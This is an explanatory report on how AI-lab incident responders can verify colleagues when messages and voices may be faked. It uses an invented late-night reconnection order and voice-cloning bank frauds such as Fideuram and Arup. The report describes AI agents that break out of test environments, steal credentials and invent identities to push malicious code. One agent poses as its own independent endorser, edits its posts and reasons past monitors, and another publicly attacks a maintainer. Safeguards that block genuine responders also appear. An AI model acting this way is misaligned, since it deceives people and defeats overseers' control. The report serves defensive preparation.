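# Authenticating colleagues during an AI incident when messages and voices may be faked

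## What has to be verified during an AI incident?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or threatens harm, acts outside its permitted scope, or is stolen or tampered with, so that people have to intervene. These responders range from the on-call engineer to the executive who decides whether to shut a system down. They are rarely in one room and work by chat, phone and video, so an order to disconnect a machine usually reaches them as text or a voice. Software can now produce both, and forged text sent from a stolen account looks as if it came from inside the company. Besides their technical work, responders must therefore establish that a person or message is who or what it claims to be (authentication) and that an authenticated person is entitled to give the instruction (authorisation).

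Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show the kinds of orders that responders may need to verify. In July, models that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, responders first denied all outbound network access to workloads in the affected research environment, and later let models back one workload at a time, under conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how staff ended every run of a cyber evaluation and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of a security alert. After isolating systems, responders must decide when to reconnect them and whose authorization to accept.

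### The example call

In an invented case, an on-call engineer at an AI lab wakes at 02:10 to a chat message from the head of security, ordering him to restore network access to a group of machines. Colleagues disconnected them six hours earlier because the model running on them had tried to reach servers outside the company. A minute later his phone rings, showing the head of security's number. The voice sounds like hers, but he has heard her speak only at two company meetings. The caller says an outside forensic firm must copy data off the machines before an automatic process deletes it at 02:30. She asks him not to mention the order in the incident channel because she suspects that someone who reads it is leaking. He has the technical access to reconnect the machines, and it would take him about two minutes.

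Nothing here is strange enough to settle the matter. Real incidents do bring in outside forensic firms, tight deadlines and confidential instructions.

### Four questions

Before he acts, the engineer needs an answer to each of these:

1. Is this a person?
2. Is it this person, the head of security?
3. Did she give this instruction, unaltered and just now?
4. May she give it?

Questions 1 to 3 concern authentication, and question 4 concerns authorisation. Treating the four separately is useful because any of them can fail while the others seem to be in order.

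Suppose the voice is software. The head of security has an AI assistant that makes calls for her, and ten minutes ago she told it to pass on this order. The account and the number are hers, the order is hers, and she has the right to give it. But the engineer is talking to a program. If he asks whether the model has stopped trying to reach outside servers, he will get the program's guess and not her knowledge. (Strictly speaking, a program cannot be the head of security either, so question 2 fails along with question 1. What survives is every sign by which he would normally recognise her.)

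The caller may also be a person impersonating a colleague. For example, a manager's deputy might think a new engineer will act faster for the manager, so he calls from her phone and uses her name to relay an order she really gave. This does no harm in this case, but the engineer had no way to tell the deputy from a thief with the same phone.

Question 3 is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the head of security really does call him and ask him to carry out the order she just sent, which was to reconnect one logging machine. If someone with control of her chat account has edited the order to cover the whole group, and neither of them reads the text aloud, her call will make the forged order seem genuine. An intruder could do nearly as well by resending an unaltered order from last month that was meant for different machines.

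Finally, an order can be invalid even if everything about the call is genuine. The lab's rules may allow only the incident commander, who runs the response, to order reconnection, or they may require a second approval. The head of security may have had the authority but lost it at midnight, when the lab took her off the incident.

A check that helps with one question may not help with another. If the engineer and the head of security had agreed on a code word in advance, her giving it would be decent evidence on question 2 but no evidence on question 4.

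### Who responds, and who may decide

Authorisation is complicated because incident response now involves many people with different roles. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that an organisation's own incident handlers once did almost all of this work. According to the guide, handlers now confirm that an incident has occurred, analyse the evidence and limit the damage. Engineers and administrators help with repair, and the owners of the affected systems advise on what to restore first. Leadership may keep the decision on drastic steps such as shutting down a critical service. Lawyers, press officers, human resources and building security also take part, as do contractors and cloud providers, some of whom may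 be in other countries.

OpenAI's response in July 2026 fits that description. Its security, safety and research staff worked with executives, outside counsel and the security firm CrowdStrike, while two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the models' behaviour. OpenAI also dealt directly with Hugging Face and with JFrog, which developed the software the models had escaped through. Many of these people would not have known one another's voices. The 2012 edition of the NIST guide, since replaced, recommended that responders' contact lists include "instructions for verifying the contact's identity", which would address part of this problem.

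Besides knowing who takes part, the engineer needs to know who may give which order. Nelson and colleagues want an organisation's policy to name the roles with authority to confiscate, disconnect or shut down equipment. For AI incidents, the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) offers a sample matrix of duties, in which the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, the AI engineer does it, lawyers advise and communications staff are notified. The matrix has no row for bringing a model back online and no column for a head of security, so an engineer with only this table could not answer question 4.

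The gap extends beyond one template. After its incident, OpenAI announced changes that included a protocol to clarify "decision rights", such as the rights to isolate systems and to approve their restoration. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) studied cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI. They found no clear thresholds for when such a case should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation across the industry's published safety frameworks.

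Much depends on the staff who are on call. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff investigated suspicious scanning inside the research network, traced it to a cyber evaluation, and advised that the run did not have to stop. The day before, agents in such an evaluation had obtained administrator credentials to an internal software server. OpenAI has since set up round-the-clock paging for the most severe alerts, and the people paged can end an experiment themselves.

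Some roles are also more useful to an impostor than others. *Expect the unexpected*, Kumakaw's 2026 slide deck from Google's Trust & Safety team, describes an incident lead who owns the response, the main communication channels and the shared document that everyone treats as the record of events. This arrangement prevents confusion, but it also lets an impostor who passes for the lead instruct every other responder at once.

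### Who might be on the line

The impostor in the example call could be an outside criminal or state, an insider, or an AI model. An outsider may be trying to steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and restoring the connection would provide a way to get them out. An insider might also be stealing, or covering up a mistake. A model could be trying to get network access to carry out whatever task it is pursuing.

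Four abilities matter for any of them: reading the responders' messages, sending messages from real accounts, imitating a voice or face, and blocking genuine messages. In the case of the engineer at 02:10, an impostor who can read messages learns which machines are isolated and who is on call. A message from a real account passes the usual check of the sender's address. Imitating a voice makes the phone call possible. Blocking is the least obvious of the four and perhaps the most harmful, because it defeats the sensible reaction. The engineer messages the head of security to confirm and gets no reply, or she spots the fraud and her warning never arrives.

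The table shows how each impostor might gain each power. The entries are inferences from how office systems work, not counts of attacks.

| Power | Outside criminal or state | Insider | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading messages | Steals an account or breaks into the chat service | Already belongs to many channels; administrators may see more | Uses access that the lab granted, or credentials it has found |
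| Sending from real accounts | Takes over a colleague's account | Has a real account; may be able to use a colleague's | Uses stolen credentials, or an account set up for it |
| Imitating a voice or face | Clones it from public recordings | Clones it from internal meetings | Needs speech software and a way to place calls |
| Blocking genuine messages | Hijacks a phone number or disables a service | Deletes messages or alters the on-call rota | Disables a service that it controls |

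Insiders start with the greatest advantage because they pass question 1 automatically, and question 2 as well if they act under their own names, so only the later questions can stop them. Insiders can include service providers as well as employees. Nelson and colleagues warn that providers often have privileged access to a client's systems, and that a provider may have a malicious employee or be compromised itself.

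The AI model is the newest entry, and the case for including it now rests partly on observed behavior. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes agents that gained credentials to Hugging Face's company messaging platform. In AISI's tests, an agent invented identities to press a software maintainer into approving malicious code.

The standard response to an intruder in the company's systems is to use an out-of-band channel, one that does not depend on the systems that may be compromised. A separate phone network could serve as one. If the channel is truly independent, an intruder cannot use access to the main systems to read, send or block messages on it. However, supposedly separate channels often share a login or a supplier. Even a truly independent channel does little to prevent imitation, because a cloned voice sounds the same on any line.

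### Two ways of being wrong

The engineer can err by accepting an impostor or forged instruction as genuine (false acceptance) or by rejecting a genuine colleague or instruction (false refusal).

OpenAI repaired its compromised software server in early July 2026 and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents were on the public internet again by a new route, even though the decision to resume was made in good faith and involved no impostor. False acceptance in the example call could do more harm, because a restoration that an impostor requests, at a time the impostor chooses, is likely to go worse.

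False refusal gets less attention, but Hugging Face experienced a form of it in the same incident. Its security team tried to analyse the break-in with leading American AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests. The Stack quoted the team as explaining that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team switched to an open Chinese model on its own machines to work through more than 17,000 log entries. Although the refusal came from software rather than a colleague, it did the same kind of damage, because real responders lost time while they were still investigating the incident.

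Whether it is worse to wrongly obey or wrongly refuse depends on the order. If the engineer wrongly refuses to reconnect the machines, the lab may lose some data and a night's work, but wrongly refusing to disconnect a model that was copying itself elsewhere could be disastrous. A wrongly paused experiment can usually be restarted. Under OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts, teams should likewise pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

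Making a given check stricter reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Four features of the example call make both more likely.

Researchers have studied urgency the most. *Theoretical basis and occurrence of internet fraud victimisation*, a 2023 review, cites work in which readers of phishing emails focused on urgent cues and overlooked the source of the message, though it also cites work that found no such effect. In *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026), payments were heavily concentrated in encounters where the scammer applied time pressure. Urgency can therefore lead people to accept a fake message, but people have also learned to distrust it. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues showed AI-written phishing emails to 180 working adults in the United States and asked what made the messages convincing or suspicious. Participants cited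 urgency 43 times as a reason to believe a message and 39 times as a reason to doubt it. They knew that the emails were simulated, so the figures describe stated reactions, not conduct at work. Even so, the close split suggests that many people would suspect fraud if a real head of security contacted them with a real deadline.

People judge less well at night, including when they must decide whether a colleague is genuine. *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings* (Kovac, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on the impairment that follows waking. It is worst at first and fades over a few minutes to two hours. It is more severe after waking between about 03:00 and 05:00, or from deep sleep. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* (2022) describes an experiment in which junior officers, woken early in the morning for a simulated crisis, made markedly worse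 decisions than a daytime group. Waking people at night did not increase anchoring, the pull of an initial number on later estimates, so the impairment does not extend to every kind of judgement. Kovac and colleagues recommend checklists and spoken double-checks for critical tasks, and a 30-minute delay where the matter is not urgent, but concede that few studies have tested such measures in the field. Sleepiness can also lead to a genuine colleague being refused, since someone who has just woken may fumble the code word.

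The effect of unfamiliarity on trust is less clear. In Francia and colleagues' survey, participants said they would click the link in 47.3% of messages where a named sender mentioned a real coworker, against 31.0% of messages from a department. The researchers did not assign senders at random, and every message that mentioned a coworker also contained the most personal detail, so the name alone may not explain the difference. Participants also said an unfamiliar sender or an unexpected channel made them suspicious, so a lab's staff may distrust an outside lawyer who first calls during an incident. Yet people can also obey a stranger who claims the right rank. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling arranged for an unknown "doctor" to telephone hospital nurses and order what looked like an excessive dose of an unapproved drug, promising the paperwork later. Hospital rules forbade this, but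 21 of the 22 nurses would have complied.

Secrecy rules out the simplest check, which is to ask someone else. Fraudsters have every reason to demand it, but so does a real head of security who suspects a leak, and an engineer who has learned to treat any request for silence as a sign of fraud will refuse her. Secrecy also deprives responders of the background they need to judge whether an order makes sense. They can lack that background even when nobody is keeping secrets. In late May 2026, one OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. In the example call, an engineer who knew why his colleagues had isolated the machines would at least have had grounds to question the order. An engineer who did not know would need someone to ask,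 and the lab would need to have already named a person whom any responder may consult, however confidential the instruction.

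## Could an AI model pose as a member of staff?

An AI model has already posed as invented people to try to get a real software developer to approve malicious code. The disclosures by AI developers and testers about the incidents of summer 2026 contain no sign that a model has posed as a particular employee to that employee's colleagues. The difference matters to the engineer in the example call because he already trusts the head of security, while a stranger would have to earn his trust.

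### The AI Security Institute incident

AISI was testing agents, AI models that work through a task over many steps without supervision. The agents had to break into a simulated company network and find hidden data. AISI ran seven models on two versions of this network, for 122 runs in all. In 10 of those runs, AISI found a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which the company sells under restrictions for cybersecurity work, took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. AISI cautions that most of the 19 belonged to one sustained line of activity by Mythos 5, so they were not 19 separate incidents.

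According to Anthropic figures in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), Mythos 5 acted out of scope in nine of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. These figures do not show which model is more dangerous, because AISI did not establish that it had tested the two under matching conditions, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

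The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. The agent searched the internet for words connected with the exercise and found two developers who had nothing to do with it. It wrongly concluded that tampering with software one of them maintained would get it into the simulated network. It proposed a change on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The change hid malicious code behind a genuine bug fix, and the maintainer had to approve it before it could take effect.

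Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student looking for projects to help with, read the proposal and warned publicly that it contained malware. Reuters (2026) reconstructed what followed from archived messages and emails. The agent denied this, then created a second account in the name of a supposed engineer in Germany and used it to agree that the code was clean. Demir thought he was arguing with a human "because it was clearly lying to me", and said the replies made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. He checked his suspicions with Anthropic's own chatbot and stood by his warning, and the maintainer rejected the change.

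The second account should worry incident responders most. Asking someone else is a sensible way to check a doubtful claim, but here the same agent controlled both accounts. A diagram from AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) describes on his weblog, shows the agent's plan to time the endorsement so that it would look independent. It also shows a forged authorisation, in the form of a fake automated notice left for other AI agents, stating that the change had been approved.

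The agent also edited its earlier posts after people challenged it, so the written record no longer matched what they had replied to. Gooding recounts in *UK Cyber Test* that, in a different run, GitHub suspended an agent's account and the agent appealed while posing as a human. By then, agents in separate runs had found that account's credentials and taken control of it. Messages from a single account could therefore come from several senders, even if no human had stolen the credentials.

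Some press reports go beyond the evidence, which suggests that the agent invented everyone it pretended to be. Malwarebytes (2026) reported that the fake accounts impersonated the real maintainers, which would come much closer to posing as a colleague. AISI's own post mentions only fake identities that the agent created. The technical report, as Willison quotes it, describes a second account "masquerading as another human user", which could be misread as meaning a real user, but its diagram labels the senders of the emails "fabricated personas". Reuters names both GitHub accounts and links neither to a real person.

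AISI notes that it had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block help with hacking. It had not told the agents which uses of the internet were off limits, and it had no monitoring that could stop an action as it happened. According to Gooding, the instructions in the two most serious Mythos 5 runs mistakenly ruled out the entry point that the agent was supposed to use. However, agents in some other runs behaved this way even with correct instructions. No agent tried to break out of its isolated environment, and AISI found no harm from the agents' behaviour.

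### Did the model treat its targets as real?

In August AISI could not say whether the model believed its targets were real people or characters in the exercise. The model's written reasoning contained evidence for both. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model judged GitHub to be "genuinely real" but still treated the developers as part of the test.

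In AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this question experimentally. On long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let Mythos 5 continue, with another program simulating the internet.

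With all 16 statements included, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 trials. Yet when the researchers asked it about the attack directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 trials. A model's answers about its conduct are therefore weak evidence of what it will do. This matters if responders plan to ask a suspect model whether it has been writing to staff.

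Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern "motivated reasoning". When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often replied that he was simulated because his project contained a file for AI coding tools, which many human programmers also use. The researchers listed 15 such invalid arguments, all of which supported carrying on. They acknowledge that their evidence about the cause is indirect and that much of it is the models' own words.

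This pattern could also make impersonation harder to catch. After a separate incident, Anthropic concluded that its monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. For the same reason, a lab that relies on such a monitor could miss a model posing as an employee.

The researchers also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the behaviour was limited to one run. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in at most 1%. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of its runs, so counting only completed attacks would miss most of the runs in which it did this.

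These rates could be too high or too low. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, so it might behave differently on the real internet. Newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to recognise that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Järviniemi and colleagues are not confident that better alignment explains the improvement.

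### Stolen credentials, and models inside the lab

In a company where staff recognise one another's names, an impostor would not get far with an invented account but might with stolen credentials, because the messages would then arrive under a colleague's real name.

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 obtained credentials, including some for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face's disclosure, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several service credentials. OpenAI attributes the intrusion mainly to an internal-only research model running with reduced safeguards. But the models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and there is no published sign that they wrote to Hugging Face's staff in an employee's name.

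Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents, covering six runs, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three organisations. Anthropic says it had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but that a misconfiguration had connected them. In one incident, Mythos 5 registered an email address, used it to open an account with a public software library, and published a malicious package there that ran on 15 real systems. The figure of six runs in 141,006 can't be used to estimate how often models impersonate people, because Anthropic was looking for runs that had reached outside systems, and it is unclear how many of the others could have done so.

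*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes the incident inside an AI developer that comes closest to a model posing as staff. OpenAI had told an internal model to post its results only to Slack, the workplace chat service. The model spent about an hour finding a flaw in its isolated environment so that it could post them publicly on GitHub instead. It disobeyed an instruction but did not pretend to be anyone. The instruction should interest security teams because it implies that the model could already post where staff talk to one another.

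Developers are also likely to meet such behaviour before anyone else does. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* highlights Anthropic's admission about an earlier model. Anthropic had added a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use, but the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, while staff were using the model under monitoring. Such a short review gave little chance to test long tasks on a network, like the one in which the AISI agent spent a day and a half on its deception.

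### Phishing emails and live calls

In a controlled study, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails to 101 participants. For one group, an AI system researched each person online and wrote a personalised email without human help. In that group, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for a generic phishing email. Each group had only about 25 people, so the study cannot show that AI and experts are equally good, but the gap between personalised and generic emails is too wide to put down to chance. Models have improved greatly since then, but clicking a link is a much smaller step than reconnecting a group of machines on someone's orders.

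The evidence for live conversation is weaker. Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents Can Perform Common Scams*, gave an OpenAI voice model tools to operate a web browser and had it attempt several telephone scams, such as obtaining a login and then using it. It succeeded in 20% to 60% of attempts, depending on the scam. The researchers played the victims themselves and went along with the caller, so they tested whether the agent could carry out the fraud while talking, not whether it could persuade a suspicious listener.

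Neither experiment tested a caller who uses a voice clone, which is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person, and who knows what happened six hours earlier. The engineer may face such a caller at 02:10.

### Which of the four powers have models shown?

No model is known to have used any of the four powers in the previous section's table against people responding to an incident. The closest evidence concerns reading messages.

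| Power | What models have done | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Reading messages | Obtained credentials to Hugging Face's messaging platform | Following responders' conversations during an incident |
| Sending from real accounts | Written to people from invented accounts; taken over accounts that other agents had made | Writing to staff from a colleague's account |
| Imitating a voice or face | Held scam calls in an experiment, with researchers as victims | Calling a responder in a colleague's voice |
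| Blocking genuine messages | Altered their own posts after a challenge | Stopping a colleague's warning or reply from arriving |

An AI model that has stolen messaging credentials is one step away from sending a message in an employee's name, and the AISI agent took a similar step when it wrote as people it had made up. The inference that a model could block a colleague's messages is more speculative, because nothing like that happened in these incidents.

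### Do permissive tests justify preparing now?

Some commentators think the events reveal more about the tests than about the models. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyber filters attacked real targets. The security writer Bruce Schneier read the instructions AISI gave its agents and concludes, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, that the models broke no rules but found loopholes in them. The law firm Pinsent Masons mentions a harsher suspicion, that the incidents were a stunt to advertise the models' power. On priorities, This Week in Security cites the cyber insurer Resilience, which saw no customer losses from AI-specific attacks but a great many from social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving access or money.

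Others read the same events as a warning. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, predicted after the Hugging Face intrusion that it would not be the last of its kind. IST placed the summer's incidents at Level 2 on a scale of its own that runs from 0, normal operation, to 5, a fundamental compromise of control. It reserves Level 2 for cases that move from a test environment to live systems and in which several warning signs converge. IST considered the AISI case the most concerning, because it joined the manipulation of people to technical skill. (IST attributes 15 of 17 actions to Mythos 5, but AISI's own count is 17 of 19.)

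IST overstates its case when it says the behaviour has appeared in deployment. The agents reached live systems, but they were all taking part in evaluations, and AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. However, at least one agent has pressured a real person outside an evaluation. Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous agent known as MJ Rathbun, which proposed a change to a widely used software library. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. The agent acted under its own name, so this was coercion and not impersonation.

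The sceptics explain well how the AISI agents reached real people, but they explain less fully why one of them invented a witness. Removing a filter and leaving a rule unwritten made the deception possible, but nobody had asked the agent to deceive anyone. The unusual settings give an ordinary company reason to expect such behaviour to be rare. An AI lab has less reason to expect that, because it routinely runs unreleased models, sometimes with reduced safeguards and access to internal systems. AISI itself warns of harm from agents "operating in an internal research or privileged-access setting", which fairly describes a lab's research network.

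Labs have reason to prepare even if this dispute is never settled. The insurer's losses show that social engineering already costs companies money, and a lab that can catch a human posing as the head of security will catch many of the same tricks from a model. A model could also fake a second opinion. In the example call, the engineer might reasonably ask in the team's chat whether anyone else knew about the order, and a model with access to two accounts could give the order from one and confirm it from the other.

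## How have voice-cloning frauds succeeded and failed?

Human criminals already give an order under one name and confirm it under another. Fideuram, an Italian private bank, lost tens of millions of euros to this trick in February 2026, after its chairman heard what he took for the voice of a lawyer he knew. The best-known cases of voice cloning in business are payment frauds like this one, and they show what people do when a familiar voice is fake and the order is urgent.

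### Fideuram, February 2026

Fideuram belongs to Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's biggest bank. According to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), Fideuram's then chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with a transaction abroad. The sender explained the odd request by alluding to technical problems that kept Intesa from acting directly, according to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026). The total was close to €100 million, within the normal range for such a deal at a bank that manages €450 billion.

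Then a man who seemed to be the managing partner of the law firm A&O Shearman in Italy telephoned. He confirmed the instruction and offered to act as intermediary. Molesini knew the lawyer personally and recognised his voice. The real lawyer had no part in this, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026). Emails that looked like the law firm's followed, with details of the companies and accounts to pay. Molesini told the finance director to go ahead, and the bank sent about €95 million, mostly to China and Hong Kong.

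None of these reports mentions Molesini trying to reach the chief executive or the lawyer on a number he already had. He may have seen no need, because the lawyer's call itself seemed like a check.

The finance director's position is the more worrying one for a lab, because he received a real instruction from the real chairman. If he had asked the first three of the four questions from the example call (is this a person, is it this person, did this person give the instruction?), the answer to each would have been yes, because the deception had happened one step earlier. Similarly, the on-call engineer could reach the real head of security, hear her confirm the order to reconnect the machines, and still be carrying out an impostor's plan, because someone posing as the chief executive had called the head of security first.

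Fideuram's internal controls flagged the fraud after the money had left. A bank in China blocked more than €40 million and sent it back. Milan prosecutors, working with colleagues in Lisbon, found another €13 million in a Portuguese bank, and Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026) says they froze it in May. Reuters puts the recovered sum at roughly €53 million and the missing sum at about €36 million. The missing money went into cryptocurrency. These figures leave about €6 million of the €95 million unexplained, possibly because of rounding, since il Giornale gives the sums as "more than" 40 million and "at least" 36 million.

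How sure is it that software produced the voice? The story comes from the newspaper *Corriere della Sera*, and Reuters confirmed it with two sources of its own, but Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment. The reports do not mention a recording of the call, so a gifted human mimic remains possible. For anyone who relies on recognising a voice, it makes little difference. Molesini knew the man and was still wrong. (Prosecutors are not investigating Molesini, who resigned in March for what he called personal reasons.)

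### The New York indictment

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three people over a scheme that used much the same sequence on a far larger scale. The details below are prosecutors' allegations, which no court has tried. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), police arrested the three in Spain and the United Kingdom between June and September, and extradition requests are pending. The "super intelligence" in the title appears to mean only AI that imitates voices and faces.

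*3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) describes the alleged method. The group often targeted people in accounting departments. An employee would receive an email that appeared to come from the chief executive, asking for help with a confidential transaction. The defendants then made a phone or video call, using AI to mimic the chief executive's voice and sometimes image. The supposed chief executive told the employee to contact a lawyer at a major firm. A member of the group, posing as the lawyer, told the employee to wire large sums to accounts around the world.

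Woollacott (2026), in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys*, reports that one defendant kept a handwritten script headed "Lawyer Call", meant to persuade victims not to discuss the matter with fellow employees. That would have prevented the one check the group did not control, which was a conversation with a colleague. An accountant who mentions a secret acquisition to a colleague may hear that the chief executive is on a plane, or that the colleague's friend at another company had the same call last month.

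Prosecutors put the total at about $129 million. The alleged victims include hospital systems in Missouri and California, a bank in Rhode Island and a pet food company in Florida, so the scheme did not depend on a weakness specific to banks. According to the indictment, it targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half. The success rate can't be calculated from these figures without knowing how many of those companies paid. It may have been low, but a scheme that costs little per attempt can make money even when most targets refuse.

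### Arup, Ferrari and a false minister

Two cases from 2024 are the usual reference points, one a success for the criminals and the other a failure.

Arup, a British engineering firm, lost about $25 million through its Hong Kong office. According to Il Post, which describes the victim as a financial institution, an employee was suspicious of a message about a confidential transaction, but then joined a video meeting in which the chief financial officer appeared to confirm the request. The officer was a deepfake, a synthetic imitation of a real person. Hong Kong police, who made the case public in February 2024, said the other colleagues in the meeting were also fake. The employee made 15 transfers and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. Police also said the figures on screen gave orders but hardly interacted with the employee, which suggests that an unexpected question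 might have exposed the deception.

In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that an executive at the carmaker Ferrari had received WhatsApp messages from an unfamiliar number that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, about a secret acquisition. A caller then convincingly imitated Vigna's voice, including his southern Italian accent. The caller attributed the unfamiliar number to the deal's confidentiality and brought up a currency transaction that the deal required. The executive noticed something slightly mechanical in the intonation and said he needed to verify who was calling. When he asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, the caller hung up.

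Reuters and il Giornale also describe a 2025 case in which the businessman Massimo Moratti sent nearly €1 million abroad. A caller using the voice of Italy's defence minister had asked him for money to free two hostages, who did not exist. The authorities later recovered almost all of what he sent.

| Case | People imitated | Channels | Request | Check before acting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
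| Fideuram, 2026 | Parent bank's chief executive; an outside lawyer | WhatsApp, phone, email | Urgent transfers for a deal abroad | None reported; the false lawyer's call seemed to confirm the order | €95 million sent; some €36 million missing |
| New York indictment, 2026 (alleged) | Chief executives; outside lawyers | Email, phone, sometimes video | Payments for a confidential transaction | Contact with a lawyer to whom the impostor had referred the victim | About $129 million across all victims |
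| Moratti, 2025 | Defence minister | Phone | Money to free hostages | None reported | Nearly €1 million, later recovered |
| Arup, 2024 | Chief financial officer and other colleagues | Message, video meeting | Confidential transfers | A video meeting that the fraudsters had arranged | About $25 million |
| Ferrari, 2024 | Chief executive | WhatsApp, phone | Help with a secret acquisition | A question about a recent book recommendation | None |

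### Why the second channel did not help

In the Fideuram, Arup and New York cases, the impostors supplied the second channel that office workers are usually told to use to confirm a surprising message. The lawyer who phoned Molesini worked for the people who had sent the WhatsApp message. The Arup employee's doubts led to a meeting that the fraudsters had staged. In the New York scheme, as prosecutors describe it, victims contacted the lawyer themselves, and they must have felt they were being careful.

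A little probability shows why such a confirmation is worthless. What a confirmation adds depends on how much likelier it is to arrive when the order is genuine than when it is forged:

odds after confirming = odds before × (chance of confirmation if genuine ÷ chance of confirmation if forged)

Suppose the engineer in the example call thinks it equally likely that the order to reconnect the machines is real or forged. The caller gives him a number for the outside forensic firm. He rings it, and a man there confirms everything. A real firm would confirm a real order, and an accomplice would confirm a forged one. The ratio is about 1, and the engineer should be exactly as unsure as before. Now suppose that he takes the firm's number from a list the lab printed last year, and that an impostor could have got control of that line in only one case in 50. The same words from the same sort of voice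 now move the odds from even to 50 to 1. (The one in 50 is invented, and the sum assumes that nobody has already deceived the firm, as the fraudsters deceived Molesini.)

A confirmation supplied by the person making the request can be worse than none, because most people feel they have verified a request after checking once. The Arup employee was suspicious at first but ended up making 15 transfers.

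Some evidence suggests that combining channels makes deception more effective. Page (2026), in *Deepfakes attacks on the rise*, cites Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which found that fake text messages combined with voice calls succeeded 40% more often than traditional email phishing. This is a relative increase, and it covers calls both with and without cloned voices.

The cloned voice may matter less than the roles the criminals play. Il Giornale places Fideuram in a line of frauds on Italian companies, including one that took €18 million from the engineering group Maire Tecnimont, and describes the cloned voice as a leap beyond them. But the Tecnimont fraud was already very similar. According to a January 2019 report in India's *Economic Times*, the criminals emailed the head of the group's Indian subsidiary, posing as the chief executive, and then held conference calls about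 a secret acquisition, with people playing the chief executive and a lawyer based in Switzerland. Cloning removes the need for an actor who can pass as a particular person, and it lets the impostor fool someone who knows that person well.

Fraudsters often pose as a lawyer because a lawyer gives the secrecy a respectable reason and has an obvious excuse to send account details. He is also an outsider, so the victim can't look him up in the staff directory or stop by his office. An AI incident can involve several outsiders whom a fraudster could impersonate in the same way, as OpenAI's response showed. The forensic firm in the example call plays the same role as the lawyer at Fideuram.

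The same excuses would also be plausible during an AI incident. The fraudsters who targeted Fideuram blamed technical problems, and those who targeted Ferrari blamed confidentiality. An AI incident usually involves both. If the lab has taken half its systems offline, a genuine responder might message from a personal number and apologize that their usual account is down.

### What stopped the failures

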